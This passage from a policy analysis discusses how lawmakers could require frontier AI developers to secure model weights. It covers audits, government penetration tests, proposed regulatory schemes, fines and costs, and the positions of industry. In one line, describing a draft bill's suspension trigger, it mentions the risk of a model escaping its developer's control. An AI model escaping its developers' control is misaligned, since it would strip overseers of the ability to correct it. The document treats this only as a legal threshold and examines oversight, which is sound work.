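The regulations specify how strong the attackers should be, so a plant can't make the exercise easier by facing a weaker team. An AI law with its own design basis threat could likewise set a minimum strength for the attackers in penetration tests.

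Plants know the date of an exercise in advance, partly because they need a second set of guards to protect the site during it. The result may therefore show the guards at their best. A single success also proves little, as the calculation above shows. The exercises are more useful for finding weaknesses, which the plant then has to fix, and decades of exercises have given the NRC a good idea of what usually goes wrong.

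In 2004 the nuclear industry hired the security company Wackenhut to supply mock attackers for security tests, even though Wackenhut guarded nearly half of the country's nuclear plants. The attackers could therefore be testing their own employer's work. In AI, a company that designs a developer's defenses shouldn't also test them for the regulator.

### Audits under state law

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the rules on safety frameworks (signed act, quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before this requirement applies.

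Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as online shops do with the companies that scan their systems. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill requires the auditor to be competent to perform the audit, including having experience with people who have technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models". It doesn't specifically require expertise in cybersecurity, so a firm experienced in testing chatbots for dangerous answers might qualify even if it has never examined a network's security.

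The audit covers weight security because the framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights. However, the auditor judges whether the developer has followed its framework, not whether the framework is good enough. Vague promises in the framework are therefore hard to audit, as well as hard to enforce.

The engrossed bill gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. It doesn't specify whether these materials include live systems and doesn't mention penetration tests, so a developer could argue that it only has to provide documents. The auditor's report must describe the audit's methods and assess the developer's internal controls, and those controls are hard to assess well from documents alone.

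According to Morrison Foerster, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Under the engrossed bill, these officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact it to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. Developers are most likely to redact the parts on weight security, so the state may never see the findings most relevant to theft. A better rule would let a few officials read the full report at the developer's offices.

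California's SB 53 does not require audits. Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the law relies on companies to design and disclose their own practices, while giving government bodies ways to verify the companies' claims. They say California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", the organizations and methods that make such checks possible.

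California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would have AI auditors enroll with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept complaints of misconduct. The 2025 draft of SB 813, also in California, would have the state approve private organizations to verify developers' safety practices, but participation would be voluntary for developers. Neither draft required audits of weight security. Enrollment would help a regulator exclude auditors with a bad record, but it wouldn't show whether a new auditor can find a hidden copy of the weights.

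### The auditor as a route to the secrets

A good security audit produces records that would help a thief, because they list every system that holds weights, the layout of the network, the people who can approve copies, and any unfixed weaknesses. An auditor who reads training code may also learn algorithmic secrets. If one firm audits five developers, a spy who gets a job at the firm or a hacker who gets into its email could learn about all five.

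The extra risk from auditors' access is acceptable if the audit prevents more theft than it enables. In a hypothetical case where repairs after an audit reduce the chance of theft by 2 percentage points a year and the auditors' access adds half a point, the first audit would be worthwhile. If a state, the EU and a government customer each send their own auditors to check the same cluster, the second and third audits add as much risk as the first but find fewer new problems. Regulators should therefore share one thorough audit where they can.

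The engrossed Illinois bill lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and restrict how they take notes, copy documents or remove them. This keeps the most sensitive material out of the auditors' own systems. But a developer could use these restrictions to make the audit difficult, for example by letting auditors see a 300-page log for one afternoon and forbidding them to take notes. The law could require the developer to keep the auditors' working papers in a locked room, so that a second auditor or a regulator can check them later.

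Auditors can also check compliance without access to the weights. They can choose which approval records to examine, watch an employee run the checks, and use a dummy file to test whether data can leave. Limiting what auditors see is harder for algorithmic secrets, but they can check who has access to a document without reading it.

Requiring security clearances for all auditors would exclude most foreign experts from a field already short of people. It makes sense to require clearances only for the few auditors who see unresolved weaknesses or test defenses against attacks by states.

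Government testers could imitate a foreign intelligence service better than most private firms could, because they know of attacks that aren't public. Mitch and colleagues include independent government penetration tests in their strictest model. But a government may want the weights for its own purposes. Developers could reduce this risk by letting testers work only on the developers' premises, with a dummy file as the target. A government may also want to keep secret a flaw it uses against other countries. A law could require testers to report every flaw they used, although an agency might then decide not to use its best ones in the tests.

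## Who should set and enforce the standard

Audits and test break-ins improve security only if somebody can make the developer fix the problems they find. A regulator, a large government customer or an industry body could do that. The government could also leave the decision to developers and offer them help. Mitch and colleagues sketch a model for each option. The first three models don't exist yet, so their names are invented.

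### Four models

| Model | Authority | Whom it reaches | What happens to a company that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards (SAFE-AI) | New act of Congress, enforced by an institute in the Commerce Department | Developers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for larger training runs | Deadline for repairs, then fines, suspension of training and public disclosure |
| Authorization for federal use (SecureAI) | White House guidance and federal purchasing rules | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Repair plan, then suspension or loss of authorization |
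| Industry certifier (FASSO) | Agreement among its members | Developers that choose to join | Repair plan, then loss of the certificate and public disclosure |
| Voluntary cooperation | Mostly existing powers | Developers that accept the government's help | Nothing |

The White House could set up SecureAI without Congress, by issuing a memorandum and adding a clause to federal contracts. The office that runs FedRAMP would then authorize developers at one of three levels. Models handling personnel records would need security between SL1 and SL3, those handling law enforcement or infrastructure data would need SL4, and those handling secret data would need SL5. The rules would also cover how a developer protects a model while building it, which FedRAMP's boundaries can leave out. But if agencies enforced the top level as written today, they would probably have to stop using frontier models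 on secret data, because no developer is known to have reached SL5.

SecureAI also works only on companies that can sell to the government. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, so the prospect of Pentagon sales would have given Anthropic little reason to comply.

FASSO's members would write the standards, accredit the auditors and settle disputes. Government officials would attend but could not vote. A developer that expected to fail could decline to join. Mitch and colleagues point out that industry-led schemes in other sectors, such as electricity, still depend on powers the government has authorized.

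Current federal policy is closest to voluntary cooperation. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the June 2026 executive order allows but does not require developers to let the government examine certain models before release. It also directs officials to set up a clearinghouse with industry for finding and fixing software flaws. Both measures might improve security, but neither requires developers to protect their model weights.

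Mitch and colleagues rate SAFE-AI highest for security and coverage but worst for the burden on industry. These ratings are reasoned judgments, since nobody has tried the first three models on AI developers.

### How SAFE-AI would treat a developer

Congress would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which now tests models by agreement with their developers, into a regulator. The president would appoint a five-member board, subject to Senate approval, to oversee its main decisions. Developers would register their models and report how much computing they used, which would determine their duties:

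| Tier | Training operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10²⁶ | Security plan with fixed controls and outcomes aimed at state attackers; regular audits; government penetration tests; continuous reporting |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Security plan with fixed controls; yearly audits |
| 3 | Less than 10²³ | Registration; fixed controls; self-certification |

In footnotes, Mitch and colleagues suggest aligning the fixed controls with SL3 and the outcomes with SL3 and SL4. Although SAFE-AI is the only mandatory scheme of the four, it would therefore stop short of SL5. A legislator would have to resolve a contradiction, because one of SAFE-AI's sample outcomes is stricter than SL4. It requires developers to prevent "sophisticated nation-state actors" from getting at the weights, with no exception for top-priority operations.

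The third tier also needs a lower limit. A student who trains a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Read literally, the scheme would require the student to register the model and meet controls that RAND designed for companies with at least two dozen security staff.

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, is in the first tier and discovers that an intruder has copied a checkpoint. It already sends the regulator regular vulnerability scans and a quarterly report on lesser events, such as failed intrusions, but it has to report this one within 72 hours. Inspectors find that engineers can approve their own requests to copy weights. They give Larkfield a corrective action plan with a deadline, perhaps 30 days for a critical failure or 90 for a moderate one, and check its progress every month.

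If Larkfield misses the deadline, the fine depends on the violation. It might be fined $100,000 to $500,000 for each gap in documentation, and up to $10 million for repeatedly failing to install core controls. For systemic failures or willful negligence, the fine would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day. At that rate, it would reach the cost of the $50 million safeguard in the earlier example after eight days, which would give Larkfield a reason to buy the safeguard.

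Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at, for example, 2 percent of annual revenue. If Larkfield's revenue is $20 billion a year, it would reach the $400 million cap after 78 days. A startup with $50 million in revenue could pay at most $1 million, however dangerous its model. Suspension is the stronger threat for such a company, because the regulator could halt training or deployment until the company fixes the problem.

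### What a mandate would cost

There seems to be no public estimate of what a mandate to secure weights would cost the industry. Mitch and colleagues warn of steep costs but give no figure. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what developers spend on their models, but gives no figure either.

The largest developers could probably afford the staff. RAND's SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people. If each person cost $500,000 a year, an invented number, the team would cost $50 million a year, or 0.25% of Larkfield's revenue.

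Delay could cost much more. Suppose a safeguard reduces the chance of theft by 5 percentage points but delays a model, and the delay costs Larkfield and its customers $1 billion. The safeguard is worth having only if a theft would do at least $20 billion of total damage. People will disagree about whether it would, because some think a stolen model could help cause a pandemic, while others expect the thief to gain only a slightly better chatbot.

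Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors estimate the costs of new rules before imposing them. Doing the same for AI security rules would provide the missing cost figures, though the harm from a stolen model would still be a guess.

### Foreign rivals and small firms

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow American developers while rivals in countries such as China face none. Supporters of a mandate can reply that a rival gains far more by stealing a finished model than by avoiding some security work. This reply is convincing for SL3, which a developer could probably phase in within a year, but less so for SL5, because moving research onto an isolated network might slow a developer enough to lose its lead.

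Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 study, argues that a developer that invests heavily in security falls behind if its rivals don't. If a U.S. mandate held every developer to the same standard, none would lose ground to domestic rivals by meeting it.

Belfield would also put pressure on other countries, by letting them import the most advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI. This could work while a few countries control the supply of chips, but those countries would have to agree to it and stop smuggling. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, so they can't answer the objection if a law is passed soon.

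A law can exempt most startups from the standard because few can afford a frontier training run. Without an exemption, the expense of complying could keep new companies out of AI. Some startups with fewer than 50 employees already find the security rules for defense contractors too expensive. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

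Unlike California's revenue test, the spending test would cover a well-funded startup with no customers. It would still exempt a startup that spends $900 million, though theft of that startup's model could do just as much harm. For such companies, it would be better to keep the duty and help them pay for it. The government already offers small defense contractors free advice and training.

### Early rules and box-ticking

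A law could also lock in the wrong rules before anyone knows which safeguards work best. Mitch and colleagues think this risk could increase because of a pilot project NIST has started to produce early drafts of AI standards faster. SAFE-AI reduces the risk by specifying only the basic controls and setting outcomes for the harder ones. The objection applies mainly to new technology, such as encrypting weights across thousands of chips. Developers can list every copy of their weights without waiting for that technology.

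Companies may also do the minimum when somebody else writes the rules. Mitch and colleagues think an industry body might get more genuine commitment, because its members would help write the standard and know which measures are worth the money. That is plausible, but the payment card industry writes its own standard, and the scanning companies it approved still certified a test shop full of security flaws. Regular break-in attempts are a more reliable remedy, because a company can't defend its security by pointing to a completed checklist if testers have just removed a dummy copy of the weights.

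### Expertise and secrecy

Critics of regulation doubt that the government has the expertise to regulate frontier developers. They are partly right, since few officials have run a training cluster. The agencies that would help are also short of staff. CISA lost some of its penetration testers in early 2025, and the agency that investigates applicants for security clearances had a substantial backlog. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in November 2026 and sought to protect its staffing.

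But Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews of powerful models. He was discussing tests of models' capabilities, but clearances matter at least as much when testers have to imitate a foreign intelligence service.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have NIST, the national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies pool their expertise to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. The proposal allows six months for this, which looks optimistic given that NIST published only a small part of its overlays in more than a year. The shortage of expertise is a good reason to fund a regulator before giving it the power to suspend training,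 but not to let companies judge themselves.

A mandate could also make powerful companies more secretive. Developers could cite security whenever they refuse to answer questions, and employees restricted to their own compartments of information would know less about what their company is doing. Anthropic proposes that companies redact public documents only as far as necessary, that independent evaluators be able to publish their concerns, and that employees be able to report problems to the government without retaliation. These protections would help, but employees can't report problems they don't know about, so someone inside the company, such as an internal inspector, would need access to every compartment.

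SAFE-AI's plan to name companies that fail could show thieves which ones have weak security. The regulator could avoid this by waiting to name a company until it has fixed the weakness, as long as there is a final date for publication.

Closer supervision also gives the government more power over the companies. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports. A government could misuse a security law to punish a developer it dislikes. One of Anthropic's options would therefore require the regulator to seek remedies in court, with a faster procedure for emergencies.

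### What only a state can supply

Even a willing developer can't do everything SL5 requires. Intelligence agencies, for example, can learn which companies a foreign state is targeting and how. Mitch and colleagues describe how agencies could share this information. Analysts who discover a phishing campaign against AI companies would write a version of their findings that leaves out their sources, and a lead agency would send it to the developers. Each developer would search its systems and report back, even if it found nothing. The lead agency would combine the answers without naming anyone, and the analysts would then give more detail to the companies that found signs of the attack.

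Companies often find that government warnings come through too many agencies and aren't specific enough to act on. One industry expert wanted less technical data, which companies can often get themselves, and more analysis that would help executives decide how much to invest in security.

The government could vet AI developers' employees by granting clearances to some, investigating others without giving them a clearance, or checking names against its databases and answering "pass" or "fail". Only citizens could get clearances. Investigations without a clearance could cover foreign researchers and leave the hiring decision to the company, but they would need new legal authority. A pass or fail answer would be quick but hard to interpret. Suppose two of 5,000 employees are foreign agents, and the check catches half of the agents but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about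 51 people, only one of them an agent, so firing everyone flagged would do a lot of harm and add little security.

Government penetration testers know about attacks that aren't public, and they can also take their time. CISA's team once spent about eight months testing a federal agency, whereas commercial tests usually last two or three. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to lead attacks on important AI systems every quarter, using deception, physical break-ins and flaws that vendors don't know about. By the earlier calculation, it takes 29 failed attacks in a row to support a claim of 90 percent security, which would take more than seven years at one attack per quarter.

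These exercises are part of Nevo's proposed national sprint toward SL5, which the White House would coordinate over two to three years. The sprint would also cover software, hardware, staff and facilities. Government researchers would develop ways to rewrite insecure software, and agencies would share their protections against hardware tampering, which they have sometimes kept to themselves. The Commerce Department would trace components from factory to data center to identify those a foreign state could compromise.

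Nevo aims to make it possible to use SL5 quickly, without requiring anyone to use it now. The government would first build small sites that run finished models. In an emergency, these sites could also hold models that prove strategically important after training, but by then a thief may already have taken the weights from the less secure cluster that trained them. Full-scale SL5 data centers would follow, which Nevo estimates would need tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these data centers and operate them with private partners.

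That is a lot of public money for protecting private companies' models. It is easier to justify if the government keeps the facilities and can choose which models go into them. Developers should still pay for SL3 and most of SL4, since much of that security protects their own property.

### Duties that tighten in phases

Belfield's proposal combines a mandate with help from the state. Developers would first have to tell the government how they protect their weights and training runs. As models became more dangerous, the government would codify these protections and make them stricter. At SL4 and especially SL5, developers might need advice and support from intelligence and security agencies.

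Phasing in the requirements answers several of the objections above. The regulator could learn from the first reports before setting technical rules, and developers could spread out their costs. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met SL3, but later estimates put the leading developers near that level, so a law passed now could require SL3 from the largest developers fairly soon.

The later phases may never take effect. Companies have more reason to lobby against an expensive SL4 rule than against a form they have to fill in, and a future Congress may have other priorities. A law could guard against this by setting a date for each phase in advance and requiring the regulator to justify any postponement publicly.

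Preparation for SL5 must also start before the last phase, because SL5's critical measures may take about five years to develop and deploy. It would make sense to begin Nevo's sprint during the first phase, when developers are only reporting or moving to SL3.

### What developers and governments want

Anthropic supports requiring developers to protect weights, algorithmic secrets and training infrastructure with a security program that is "robust to external and insider threats". Developers would have to run penetration tests and tell the government what kinds of problems they found. They would also have to report any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights within 15 days, even if nobody was injured, which would close the main gap in the state laws' reporting rules.

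However, Anthropic doesn't name a security level or standard that the program must meet. It wants fines that grow with revenue for developers that skip evaluations, fail to publish a safety framework or don't report incidents, but it doesn't list weak security as grounds for a fine. If Congress copied the list, a developer whose weak security made a theft easy might not be fined if it reported the theft promptly.

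In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had quietly pitched a draft bill to lawmakers. According to CNA, the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Poor protection of the weights alone would apparently not be grounds for suspension. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House.

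OpenAI also wants a federal law. Its 2026 paper *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposes building one on the existing state laws and making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety. *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, also from OpenAI, argues that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, the blueprint includes yearly outside audits and mandatory reports of unauthorized access to weights, but wouldn't let CAISI block a model's release. The state laws don't set a minimum level of security, so a federal law built on them would need to add one.

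Legislatures have so far preferred modest laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of developments through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that mirrored industry practice passed. SAFE-AI would go well beyond anything that has passed, though a serious theft might make legislatures more willing to adopt stricter laws.

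Outside the United States, the European Union comes closest to SAFE-AI in legal authority, because it can fine developers whose protection is inadequate. But its Code of Practice lets each company set its own security goal, giving developers even more discretion than FASSO would. CSIS found four measures for frontier developers that appear repeatedly in American and foreign legislation, so governments are already converging to some extent on how to regulate frontier models.

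Belfield proposes that an international agency harmonize and monitor national rules. If its inspectors examined training clusters directly, they would see network maps and lists of weaknesses that their own governments might want. For weight security, the agency would do better to check whether each country's regulator is competent and independent, and leave inspecting the clusters to that regulator.
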